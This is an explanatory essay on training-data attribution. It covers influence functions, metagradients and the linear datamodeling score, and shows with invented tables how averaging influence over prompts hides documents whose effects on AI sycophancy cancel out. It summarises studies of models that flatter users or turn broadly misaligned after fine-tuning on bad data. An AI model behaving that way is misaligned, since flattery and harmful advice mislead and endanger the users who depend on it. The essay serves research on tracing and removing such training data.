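# How Averaging over Prompts Hides Opposing Effects of Training Documents on a Model's Behavior

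## Influence scores, the prompt-by-document matrix and its average

Training-data attribution traces a trained model's behavior back to the examples it learned from. If a language model flatters its users, for example, an attribution method assigns each training document a score for how much it raised or lowered the flattery. Flattery is a disposition, meaning a tendency measured as a rate or a mean score over many prompts, so no single reply can establish it. A document can therefore have a separate score for each prompt or one score for the whole disposition. Researchers usually report the single score, which is the average of the per-prompt scores.

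### The counterfactual question

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked what a model would predict if one training point had been missing. The direct test is to delete the point, retrain the model and compare predictions. That takes one training run per document, which is infeasible for a corpus of millions. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, came close to this brute-force approach. They trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset. For every test image, they then fitted a linear rule that predicts a classifier's output from which training images were present.

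Calculus offers a cheaper route. Attach to each document a weight that multiplies its loss during training, the loss being the penalty for predicting that document badly. A weight of 1 is ordinary training, 0 leaves the document out, and 1.01 counts it slightly more than its neighbors. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write w for the list of weights, A for the whole training procedure, which turns w into trained parameters, and φ for a measurement function, which turns trained parameters into one number. Chained together, these give a function from weights to measurement:

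f(w) = φ(A(w))

The influence of document i is ∂f/∂wᵢ, the slope of f with respect to the document's weight wᵢ, evaluated where every weight equals 1. A small increase in the document's weight raises the measurement if the influence is positive and lowers it if the influence is negative.

A slope also gives an estimate of the effect of larger changes. Removing document i changes its weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted change in the measurement is minus its influence. For a set of documents, it is minus the sum of their influences. The estimate gets less accurate as the weights change more, because f is curved and the estimate follows a straight line. Ilyas and Engstrom's predictions were nearly perfect when they removed a random 1% of the training set and noticeably worse at 20%.

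### Choosing what to measure

Any number computed from the model can serve as a measurement function if it changes smoothly with the parameters. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) provides a suitable one for flattery. Each test item states the user's opinion and offers two answers, one of which agrees with it. The "sycophancy logit" is the log-probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other, in effect the log-odds of a flattering reply to that prompt. A positive value means the model leans toward agreement. The test set has 300 questions, each presented in both answer orders because one of the two models studied, Gemma 2 27B, had a 93% bias toward the answer in position A. The same items can also be used to calculate the rate of flattering answers, which was 59.7% for Gemma and 84% for Qwen 3 32B before any intervention.

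The rate is easier to explain to an outsider, but it is the wrong thing to differentiate. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied which training sentences lead a model to prefer a grammatical sentence over a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Accuracy on such pairs stays flat as the parameters change and then jumps when a preference flips, so its gradient is either zero or undefined. The paper therefore based its objective on the difference in log-probability between the two sentences. Ilyas, Park and colleagues had earlier made much the same choice for image classifiers, partly because a right-or-wrong label doesn't record how confident the model was.

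The drawback of this substitution is that a document can raise the log-odds of flattery on every prompt without changing any reply, if none of the prompts was near the point where the model would switch to flattery.

### The influence-function formula

The classical way to get these slopes without retraining starts from an idealized picture, in which training finds the parameters θ₀ that minimize the average loss over n documents. Now add a small extra weight ε to the loss L of one document z. The minimum shifts to θ(ε), and at the new minimum the gradient of the whole objective is still zero:

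∇(average loss) + ε ∇L(z) = 0, both gradients taken at θ(ε)

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction around θ₀. The last step is the chain rule. If the parameters move by dθ/dε, the measurement moves by its own gradient times that movement:

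influence of z on φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

From right to left, the factors in the formula are the document gradient ∇L(z), the inverse curvature H⁻¹ and the prompt gradient ∇φ. The document gradient points in the direction that increases the document's loss. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so the formula has a minus sign. The inverse curvature scales that movement, and Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points. A document moves the parameters a long way in a direction that barely changes the loss on the rest of the data. The prompt gradient then converts the change in the parameters into a change in the measurement.

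A model with one parameter makes the signs easy to check. Let the curvature be 2, the document gradient −1 and the prompt gradient 3. The influence is −3 × ½ × (−1) = 1.5, so extra weight on this document raises the measurement. With a curvature of 6, the other documents resist more and the influence falls to 0.5. Removing the document corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted effect of removal in the first case is −1.5/n. (The weights wᵢ run on a different scale from ε, since each document starts with a 1/n share of the average loss. The slope in wᵢ is the formula's value divided by n, a constant that leaves every ranking of documents alone.)

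Sign conventions differ between papers. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) omits the minus sign from the formula. Dai and colleagues write the formula for removing training text instead of adding it, which flips the sign, and they measure a loss, which flips the meaning again, so a positive score in their work marks a sentence that helps. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) also measures a loss, but its positive scores mark blocks of training text that do harm. For a disposition, the simplest reading is the literal one, in which a positive number means that the document raises the behavior, whether or not anyone wants it.

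In practice, researchers first multiply each prompt's gradient by the inverse curvature, then take the dot product of the result with each document's gradient. The multiplication takes the most compute, and this order requires it only once per prompt, however many documents are scored. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used this approach and extended influence functions to language models of up to 52 billion parameters.

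Real language models depart from this ideal. Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and many parameter settings may fit the data equally well, in which case H has no inverse. Grosse and colleagues replace H with an approximate curvature matrix plus a small damping term, which is always invertible. The resulting score instead approximates how the finished model would respond to extra weight on a document if a penalty held it close to its present outputs and parameters. They expect it to miss large reorganizations during training. The score is therefore evidence about models close to the trained one, and only indirectly about what a different training run would have produced.

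### Metagradients and the linear datamodeling score

A metagradient avoids the idealization by differentiating through the training run. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced an algorithm called REPLAY that works backward from the final training step to the first. At each step, it adds up how the data weights affected the outcome through that step. It recomputes intermediate states from a few saved ones instead of storing them all. Differentiating with respect to the data weights gives the exact slope ∂f/∂wᵢ for every document at once, with no assumption about minima. Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that each measurement takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

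Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often yield infinite or useless metagradients, and that computing influence exactly may require modifying the routine so that small changes in the weights have orderly effects. The method also fixes the random seed and the data order, so the result applies to one specific model rather than the average model that the same data would produce.

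Even an exact slope can predict poorly, so influence scores should be tested against retraining. The usual test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), proposed by Park and colleagues. An experimenter draws many random subsets of the training data and retrains the model on each. For each prompt, adding up the influence scores of the documents in a subset gives a predicted measurement for the model retrained on it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual measurements across the retrained models. A score of 1 means the predictions put the models in exactly the right order, and random predictions would score 0 on average. The LDS reported for a whole test set is the average of these per-prompt correlations.

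Metagradients can do very well on this test. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the data at random, they reached 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for a two-billion-parameter language model under instruction tuning. Existing methods reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing for the language model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) retrained 300 models for each removal fraction and got 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.995 for a small language model fine-tuned on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. With 5% removed, the CIFAR-10 score fell to 0.78.

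Influence scores have been less reliable over long training runs. Lee and colleagues trained an 86-million-parameter model from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The running metagradient grew by about half a percent per step until, after 30,518 steps, 44.7% of the scores were no longer finite. Clipping the metagradient kept the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 on two seeds. In a somewhat larger model, the LDS over stretches of 100 steps was between 0.86 and 0.99. The strong results come from fine-tuning, short stretches of training and small models, so a score from a full pretraining run needs its own check before anyone relies on it.

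### From single scores to a matrix

Everything so far concerns one measurement. A disposition involves many, one for each prompt p, each with its own measurement function φₚ and list of influences. Stacking these lists as rows gives the influence matrix Y, with a row for each prompt and a column for each training document. The entry Yₚᵢ is the influence of document i on the measurement for prompt p, so a column shows how one document influences the measurements across all prompts.

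Chen and colleagues, who define the matrix in this way, also split it into two factors. Let vₚ be the prompt gradient, the gradient of φₚ with respect to the final parameters, and let V be the matrix with these gradients as its columns. Let J be the matrix whose i-th column Jᵢ records how every parameter of the trained model shifts when document i gets slightly more weight. By the chain rule each entry is a dot product,

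Yₚᵢ = vₚᵀ Jᵢ

and for the whole table

Y = Vᵀ J

V contains all information about the prompts, and J contains all information about the documents and the training run. The classical formula is one estimate of J, with Jᵢ equal to −(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ), while a metagradient uses the true J of the run. Nobody writes J out, because it has a row for every model parameter, 92 million in the TinyStories experiment. REPLAY instead takes any gradient v and computes vᵀJ directly.

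The table is a manageable size. Chen and colleagues computed exact versions with up to 1,000 test images against 50,000 training images, and with up to 600 text queries against 2,048 training passages, using one replay per row. Ilyas, Park and colleagues produced a table with the same layout, for 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images, by fitting linear rules to their retrained classifiers, without differentiating through training.

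### Averaging the rows

Now take the disposition as a whole. Its natural smooth measure is the mean of the per-prompt measurements over the k prompts:

m(θ) = (1/k) (φ₁(θ) + … + φₖ(θ))

The gradient of a mean is the mean of the gradients. Write v̄ for the average of v₁ to vₖ. The influence of document i on the disposition is then

v̄ᵀ Jᵢ = (1/k) (v₁ᵀ Jᵢ + … + vₖᵀ Jᵢ) = (1/k) (Y₁ᵢ + … + Yₖᵢ)

which is the mean of the i-th column of Y. It makes no difference whether one averages the prompt gradients first and computes a single list of influences, or computes the entire matrix and averages its rows afterward. The two procedures give the same number for every document, apart from rounding. Chen and colleagues state the general version: for any list of coefficients z, feeding the combined gradient Vz into one replay returns zᵀY, the corresponding combination of rows. The average is the case in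 which every coefficient is 1/k, and it costs one replay where the matrix costs k.

The identity holds for any set of documents and prompts, even if the prompts have nothing in common. If a method approximates H⁻¹ and uses the same approximation for every prompt, the scores are approximate, but the single list is still the exact average of the rows.

In their study of grammar, Dai and colleagues combined between 307 and 462 sentence pairs into a single objective for each of 15 grammatical phenomena, and computed one score per training sentence. Each type of pair counts equally, however many pairs it contains, and the loss gives little weight to pairs on which the model already confidently prefers the correct sentence. The result is therefore a weighted average of the rows for the raw log-probability differences. They then divided each score by a quantity that depends only on the training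 sentence. The identity still holds, because each training sentence has the same divisor in every row. Rescaling each row to equal length before averaging would break the identity, because long and short rows would then be weighted differently than they are in the mean measurement.

Some methods other than influence functions also average over prompts before scoring. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an attempt to trace flattery to its training examples through a model's internal activations. The method compares the activations before and after a round of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. It averages the difference over all N evaluation questions into one vector, then scores each training example by the cosine of the angle between that vector and the example's own vector.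 Dividing by the length of the averaged vector scales all scores equally, so the ranking is again the same as if per-question scores were averaged.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Four prompts measure the model's disposition to flatter. P1 and P2 ask for feedback on the user's own work, where the flattering reply is unearned praise. P3 and P4 are factual disputes, where the flattering reply gives in to a user who is wrong. The training set has five documents, A to E. Each entry is one document's influence on the log-odds of a flattering reply to one prompt, in arbitrary units.

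| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (feedback) | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| P2 (feedback) | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| P3 (dispute) | 2 | −6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| P4 (dispute) | 2 | −6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Average influence** | **2** | **0** | **2** | **2** | **0** |

The bottom row is the average of each column, for instance (6 + 6 − 6 − 6)/4 = 0 for document B. Averaging the gradients first gives the same result. Suppose the model has only two parameters. P1 and P2 depend only on the first, with gradient (1, 0), and P3 and P4 depend only on the second, with gradient (0, 1). To match the table, extra weight on document B must shift the parameters by (6, −6), and extra weight on document A must shift them by (2, 2). The average of the four gradients is (½, ½). Its dot product with B's shift is 3 − 3 = 0, and with A's shift it is 1 + 1 = 2, as in the table.

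Documents A, C and D each have an average influence of 2, and documents B and E each have an average of 0, although all five columns are different.

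## The case for one score per document

Someone who reports one score per document could defend the bottom row of that table. The question was how each document affects the model's disposition to flatter, which is the rate at which it flatters. If document B makes flattery more common in feedback and less common in disputes by the same amount, the model flatters as often with B as without it, and zero is the right answer. The zero doesn't show where the flattery happens, but neither does an overall rate, so anyone who wants to know that should measure separate rates for feedback and disputes.

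Decisions about training data have the same form. A developer can delete B or keep it, but can't delete it for P1 and P2 and keep it for P3 and P4, because all four prompts go to the same model. Deleting B therefore has one net effect on how often the model flatters.

### Cost and noise

Averaging also takes less compute, since it needs one metagradient run instead of one per prompt. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, relied on this to study whether volunteers who add animal-welfare material to Wikipedia affect language models. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 236 passages, half of them from the volunteers' edits. They scored every passage against a set of 80 questions about animal welfare and a control set of 90 general questions about the same subjects. With one run per set in each of five training orders, the study took ten runs. With one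 run per question, it would have taken 850. In all five orders, the ten most influential passages for the animal-welfare set were volunteers' edits, compared with four to six out of ten for the control set. The single score made it practical to repeat the runs, which was useful because the ranks of individual passages changed with the training order.

The saving is smaller for influence functions because the document gradients are the same for every prompt. In *Bergson*, a description of their open-source attribution library, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) advise researchers with many prompts to store those gradients on disk and reuse them.

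Averaging also reduces noise. If each entry in the table has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors for different prompts are independent, the error in a mean over k prompts has standard deviation σ/√k, so averaging over 100 prompts reduces it to a tenth. This matters because methods that use little compute estimate a document's effect on a single prompt poorly. Quirke and colleagues retrained the small language model GPT-2 400 times and computed the LDS over 50 test items. Metagradients scored 0.983. Two methods that need less compute scored far lower, with 0.257 for an influence function with approximate curvature and 0.184 for a faster method with compressed gradients.

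The weak premise here is that errors are independent across prompts. A bad approximation of the curvature, or a badly compressed document gradient, affects the scores for every prompt. If the errors for any two prompts have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k], which never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of 0.25, averaging over 100 prompts only halves the standard error, and adding more prompts hardly helps.

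### Averages in current practice

Several safety papers from 2026 average this way. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in general. They took models that others had fine-tuned on insecure code and collected the models' harmful replies to questions unrelated to code. They then scored each training example by the mean similarity between its gradient and the gradients of all those replies. A randomly chosen insecure example outscored a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% for a Qwen model, where chance is 50%. Before the insecure-code training, the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%.

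In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested their scores by retraining. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then collected ten replies to each of 44 questions. A second model rated each reply from 0 to 9 for how well it fitted human values. Paulo and colleagues subtracted each question's mean rating from its replies' ratings, weighted each reply's gradient by the difference, and combined the results into a single gradient for the disposition. They then gave each training example one score. When they removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores and retrained, the share of misaligned replies fell from about 45% to about 40%. When they removed the lowest 20% instead, it rose to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% made little difference.

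Their next check is probably the best evidence that averaging loses little. They recomputed the scores with only 22 or 36 of the 44 questions, and the new rankings predicted the results of retraining about as well. They also divided the questions into everyday advice, the model's persona and worldview, and safety. Scores from one category still predicted misalignment in the other two, and scores from the matching category did only slightly better. This shouldn't have happened if different documents were responsible for misalignment in each category. Still, every document in each training set was bad advice on a single subject, which leaves less room for opposing effects than a general corpus would. The comparison also can't detect conflicts between individual questions within a category.

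The practice extends beyond safety. Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026), in *AFRILANGTUTOR*, gave each example in a language-tutoring dataset one score against a validation set, and every score was positive. In a test of data selection, however, *STRIDE* (2026) keeps the full table instead of averaging, and gives each training example its best rank over all the test questions, because different questions may rely on different training data. Reddy and colleagues also replaced the single average with one per cluster when they filtered a large fine-tuning dataset for safety. They clustered 43,469 unsafe replies and compared each document with the average of each cluster.

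### The measurement has to be a probability

The argument from rates works only if the averaged measurement is a rate, and log-odds are not rates. Log-odds are still commonly used. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), for example, builds its document scores from the log-odds of individual tokens. Converting log-odds to probabilities changes which documents matter.

Let p be the probability of a flattering reply and ℓ its log-odds. Then

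p = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), and so dp/dℓ = p(1 − p)

A document's influence on the probability is therefore p(1 − p) times its influence on the log-odds. With j labeling the prompts, the influence of document i on the rate is

(1/k) [p₁(1 − p₁) Y₁ᵢ + … + pₖ(1 − pₖ) Yₖᵢ]

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. At p = 0.02 it is only 0.0196, because the same shift in log-odds barely changes a probability already close to zero.

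In the invented example, suppose the model flatters half the time on the feedback prompts, P1 and P2, but only 2% of the time on the disputes, P3 and P4. Document B changes the log-odds by 6 per unit of weight on the first pair and by −6 on the second. Its influence on the probability is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 for each feedback prompt and 0.0196 × (−6) ≈ −0.12 for each dispute. B's average log-odds influence is zero, yet to first order it raises the mean rate of flattery over the four prompts by about 0.69 per unit of weight. If the model instead flattered half the time in disputes and 2% of the time in feedback, the same log-odds influences would lower the mean rate by about 0.69.

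The same calculation for all five documents gives the second row below.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-odds influence | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Influence on the rate | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Change in the rate after one full unit of weight | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0 |

B goes from joint last to first, and C and D, which had the same score, now differ by a factor of almost 13. These changes don't justify keeping the table, because the corrected score is still one number per document and still takes one run. The researcher only has to multiply each prompt gradient by p(1 − p) before averaging.

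The third row is a bigger problem for the single score. It is calculated by assuming that the log-odds keep changing in a straight line as the weight grows by a full unit, then converting the result for each prompt back into a probability. B's effect levels off because the feedback prompts soon reach nearly 100% flattery. D's effect grows because it lifts the disputes from 2% to about 53%. A developer worried about a behavior that is still rare would want to know about D, but its influence on the rate gives almost no sign of this increase. Calculating the third row requires the separate log-odds influence for each prompt. One document among thousands usually changes the log-odds so little that the slope is good enough, but this is less safe to assume when a developer removes a fifth of the training data.

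For free-form replies, the method of Paulo and colleagues handles the weighting. Suppose a reply is rated 1 if it flatters and 0 if it doesn't, and flattering replies occur with probability p. The gradient of log p is (1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds, so the average of rating times gradient is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds, which equals the gradient of p. Subtracting the question's mean rating leaves this unchanged on average, apart from a constant factor. A question whose ten replies all get the same rating adds nothing to the total, which is correct if the model's behavior on that question is already settled.

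Other settings can undo the weighting. An example configuration for the library of Quirke and colleagues, which uses a set of biosecurity questions, enables both averaging and rescaling gradients to unit length. If the rescaling comes first, every question counts equally, however close the model is to changing its answer, and the result does not measure influence on any rate. All of this also assumes that the model samples its replies. If it always gives the more probable one, p(1 − p) only roughly indicates which prompts are close to switching.

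### Replacing prompts with a direction

The noise argument assumes that differences in a document's score between prompts are error. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that a score computed from a single test example largely reflects that example's surface wording, which would make many of these differences error. They cite earlier work in which simple keyword matching rivaled influence scores at tracing facts to their sources. In one of their tests, a fine-tuned model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Standard influence scores linked the reply to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food.

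Their alternative is to measure a trait inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers called activations. A direction v in the space of activations can correspond to a trait such as flattery, so that activations lie further along v when the trait is present. Researchers can find such a direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to separate activations with the trait from those without it, or with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features.

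The new measurement function is the activation's component along that direction. For a test input x with activations a(x),

f(x) = v · a(x)

Let D(x) be the matrix of derivatives of these activations with respect to the model's parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient of f is D(x)ᵀv. This takes the place of the prompt gradient in the influence formula, and the rest stays the same. Up to sign, the influence of document z is

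(D(x)ᵀv)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

D(x) still depends on the prompt. Kowal and colleagues collected the fine-tuned model's replies, ranked them by how strongly they showed the trait, and averaged the gradients over the top few. Concept Influence therefore still averages over prompts, but the measurement it averages should depend less on wording. Using only the top reply gave much the same results as using the top five, as one would expect if the direction removes most of the differences between prompts.

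Two further approximations remove the prompt from the score. Replacing H with the identity matrix gives vᵀ D(x) D(z)ᵀ g, where g is the gradient of the document's loss with respect to its activations. Replacing D(x) D(z)ᵀ with the identity as well leaves only v · g. Every prompt then has the same row of scores, so the method assumes that prompts never conflict.

Kowal and colleagues then connect v · g to a method called projection difference. Training on a document pulls the model's activations away from those of the reply it would have given and toward those of the reply in the document. Projection difference measures how far that change goes along v:

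v · [a(document's reply) − a(model's own reply)]

A still simpler method, the vector filter, drops the second term, so it doesn't require generating the model's own replies. For 1,000 training examples, standard influence functions took 1,161 seconds and Concept Influence took 1,170, not counting the time to approximate the inverse curvature. Projection difference took 142 seconds and the vector filter took 57.

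To compare the methods, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half benign and half bad. The four kinds of bad examples were extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to math problems. The researchers ranked the examples in each dataset with each method, removed those at the top or bottom, retrained, and had another model rate the retrained model for "evil" from 0 to 100. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The most striking result came from selecting data instead of removing it: training on the full insecure-code dataset produced an evil score of about 1, while training on a subset chosen for high influence raised it to around 10.

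The methods that need little compute did well when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the math dataset. For flattery, projection difference was the best method on the opinions and medical datasets. On a real collection of assistant conversations, the vector filter did best. Training on the 5% of examples it ranked safest gave an evil score of 0.8, against about 2.3 for training on the full dataset, and both models scored 67 on a test of conversational ability.

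These results show that a direction can be a better target than the text of a few replies. They don't show that it beats a well-built average over many prompts, because the influence functions in the comparison used at most five replies chosen for their evil content. The method of Paulo and colleagues, with 440 rated replies, would be a harder opponent. (A later section compares averaged with per-prompt activation vectors.)

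The premise about wording also has mixed support. *Under the Influence* (2026) finds that high-scoring pretraining examples are relevant on average but don't always have the property under study, and notes that a high score may come from some other feature that the example shares with the prompt. Averaging removes such a feature only if it varies between prompts. If every prompt is a request for advice, the average will still be higher for documents that give advice. Paulo and colleagues deal with this by comparing good and bad replies to the same question, which cancels what the replies have in common. However, Reddy and colleagues compared secure and insecure code examples that were closely matched on the surface, and the gradients for the Mistral model still separated them well, so gradient scores can evidently pick up more than wording, at least after averaging.

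### When one disposition has several directions

A single direction can safely replace many prompts only if the disposition has just one direction. Suppose unearned praise has a direction v₁ and giving in to a mistaken user has a different direction v₂. A probe trained on both kinds of flattery might learn their average, v = ½(v₁ + v₂). On any fixed set of prompts, influence is linear in v, so a document's score for the average direction is the average of its scores for v₁ and v₂. A document like B, which scores +6 for v₁ and −6 for v₂, again scores zero. This time wording doesn't cause the cancellation, and a better probe for the average direction wouldn't prevent it.

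The remedy is to give each document one score per direction. In the invented example, two scores are enough to distinguish all five documents: (2, 2) for A, (6, −6) for B, (4, 0) for C, (0, 4) for D and (0, 0) for E. This still requires far fewer scores than one per prompt.

There is some reason to expect a single main direction for emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues cite work in which models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad data converged on a shared internal direction for general misalignment, and the transfer between question categories that Paulo and colleagues observed fits this. There is less evidence of a single direction for flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scores training data by its average projection onto a sycophancy direction, which assumes that one direction is enough. The paper also pushes a model's activations along a direction while it answers 20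 held-out prompts, then reports the average change in sycophancy and the number of prompts on which it rose or fell. A direction that raised flattery on some prompts and lowered it on others would be a poor proxy for a general tendency to flatter, however large the average change.

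## What an average discards about how a disposition is composed

In the invented example, deleting document B lowers the log-odds of a flattering reply by 6 on each feedback prompt and raises them by 6 on each dispute. If the model had flattered half the time on each of the four prompts, then without B it would almost never give unearned praise and would almost always give in to a mistaken user, but its overall rate of flattery would still be 50%. B's average influence is zero, as is that of document E, which has no effect on any prompt.

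### Splitting a column into mean and variance

A short calculation shows how much of a column its average preserves. Write Ȳᵢ for the average influence of document i, and dₚᵢ = Yₚᵢ − Ȳᵢ for the amount by which the entry for prompt p differs from it. Squaring the entries and averaging over the k prompts gives

(1/k) Σₚ Yₚᵢ² = Ȳᵢ² + (2Ȳᵢ/k) Σₚ dₚᵢ + (1/k) Σₚ dₚᵢ²

where Σₚ is a sum over prompts. Differences from an average always sum to zero, so the middle term drops out and leaves

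mean square = squared mean + variance over prompts

For document B, the mean square is 36 and the squared mean is 0, so the variance is 36. For document A, the mean square is 4 and the variance is 0.

Multiplying the mean square by k gives the column's energy, the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying the squared mean by k gives the energy left after replacing every entry with the average.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
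|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average influence | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Variance over prompts | 0 | 36 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Energy | 16 | 144 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Energy kept by the average | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Cancellation ratio | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | undefined |

Averaging keeps 48 of the matrix's total energy of 224, about 21%. Document B accounts for 144 of the 176 units lost.

That 21% needs a benchmark, because averages lose energy even when no document has opposing effects. Treat each prompt's row as a vector, and let c be the average cosine of the angle between two different rows. The cosine is 1 if the same documents influence two prompts in the same proportions, 0 if the rows are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites. When all rows have the same length, as they do here, the averages keep this fraction of the energy:

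[1 + (k − 1)c] / k

Averages over 100 unrelated prompts keep 1%, while averages over 100 prompts with an average cosine of 0.25 keep about 26%. In the example, the average cosine c is −1/21, so the averages keep slightly less than the 25% they would keep if the four rows were unrelated. A low fraction can therefore come from opposing effects, unrelated effects, or estimation error, which makes rows look unrelated.

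The cancellation ratio in the last row of the table singles out opposing effects. It is the absolute value of a column's mean divided by the mean of its absolute values:

r = |Ȳᵢ| / [(1/k) Σₚ |Yₚᵢ|]

The ratio r is 1 when no signs conflict and 0 when the positive and negative entries cancel completely. The share of the column's absolute influence that has the minority sign is (1 − r)/2, which is 10% at a ratio of 0.8 and 25% at a ratio of 0.5. Document E has no ratio because the numerator and denominator are both zero. For a document with very little influence, estimation error can largely determine the ratio, so it is best to report the size of the influence too.

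The ratio also depends on whether influence is measured in log-odds or probability. Converting from log-odds to probability with the factor p(1 − p) keeps every sign the same but changes how much each prompt counts. If the model flatters half the time on feedback and 2% of the time in disputes, B's ratio rises from 0 to 0.85. A researcher who reports influence on a rate should also calculate the ratio from probability influences.

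### Conflict, concentration, overlap and the mix of prompts

Besides conflict of sign, the average loses three other things, one of which is how concentrated a document's effect is on particular prompts. Documents A and C both have an average of 2 and a cancellation ratio of 1, but A raises flattery by 2 on every prompt, while C raises it by 4 on feedback and not at all in disputes. Deleting C would therefore not help a developer who is worried that the model confirms users' factual mistakes. The variance across prompts distinguishes the two documents, since it is 0 for A and 4 for C.

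Neither statistic shows which documents act on the same prompts. C and D have the same average, variance and cancellation ratio. Together they raise the log-odds by 4 on every prompt, exactly as two copies of A would. Two copies of C raise them by 8 on feedback and have no effect in disputes. Both pairs have a combined average influence of 4, but the covariance between the columns is −4 for C with D and 4 for C with its copy. The variance of the combined effect is therefore 4 + 4 − 8 = 0 for the first pair and 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 for the second. The covariance can't be computed from statistics for individual documents, however detailed, and requires the matrix or at least the products of its columns.

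The average also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose the prompts no longer count equally, and give prompt p a relative weight uₚ, with the weights averaging 1. The document's new score is the mean of uₚYₚᵢ, and by the definition of covariance this is

new score = Ȳᵢ + cov(u, Yᵢ)

A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so changing the mix of prompts moves a document's score by at most the standard deviation of the weights times the standard deviation of the document's column. If three quarters of the prompts ask for feedback, each feedback prompt has a relative weight of 1.5 and each dispute 0.5, so the weights have a standard deviation of 0.5. B's column has a standard deviation of 6, so its score can move by at most 3, and in this case it moves by the full 3.

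| Share of feedback prompts | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | −3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 75% | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

B comes last in the first mix and ties for first place in the third, while A scores 2 in all of them.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* contains an example of this dependence, although it concerns a whole stage of training and not a single document. In one of its tests, a model answers mathematical and medical questions and is then given arguments against its correct answers. The test measures how often the model switches to a wrong answer. For the open model OLMo 3 7B, preference training raised this rate from 60.5% to 63.8% overall. The rate rose from 46.9% to 53.5% on the mathematical questions but fell from 86.7% to 82.2% on the medical ones. Judging from these figures, medical questions made up a little over a third of the weight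 in the overall rate. If they had made up more than about 60%, the same two changes would have lowered the overall rate. The medical decrease is not far outside the margin of error, which is about 2.5 points on each rate, so the example is better evidence that the weighting matters than that preference training makes the model less likely to give in on medical questions.

### One disposition or several with the same name

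These losses matter most for the claim that a model has a single disposition to flatter. Two models could be identical except for two training documents, which are A and a copy of A for the first model and C and D for the second. To first order, each pair raises the log-odds of flattery by a total of 4 on every prompt. The two models therefore flatter equally often on each of the four prompts, and measuring separate rates for feedback and disputes would not tell them apart.

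The two models respond differently when the training data changes. Deleting one document from the first model's data lowers its log-odds of flattery by 2 on both feedback and disputes. Deleting C from the second model's data lowers them by 4 on feedback and doesn't change them on disputes. Flattery in the first model is one tendency that a document strengthens or weakens as a whole, while in the second it is two tendencies that happen to be equally strong.

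The distinction matters in practice because developers test remedies on a limited set of prompts. If the model has one disposition, a change in the data that reduces flattery in feedback should also reduce it in disputes, but if it has two, success on feedback is no evidence about disputes. Averages can't distinguish these cases, since a mean can be computed for any set of prompts, related or not. Transfer between kinds of prompt is better evidence, and Paulo and colleagues found a good deal of transfer for emergent misalignment.

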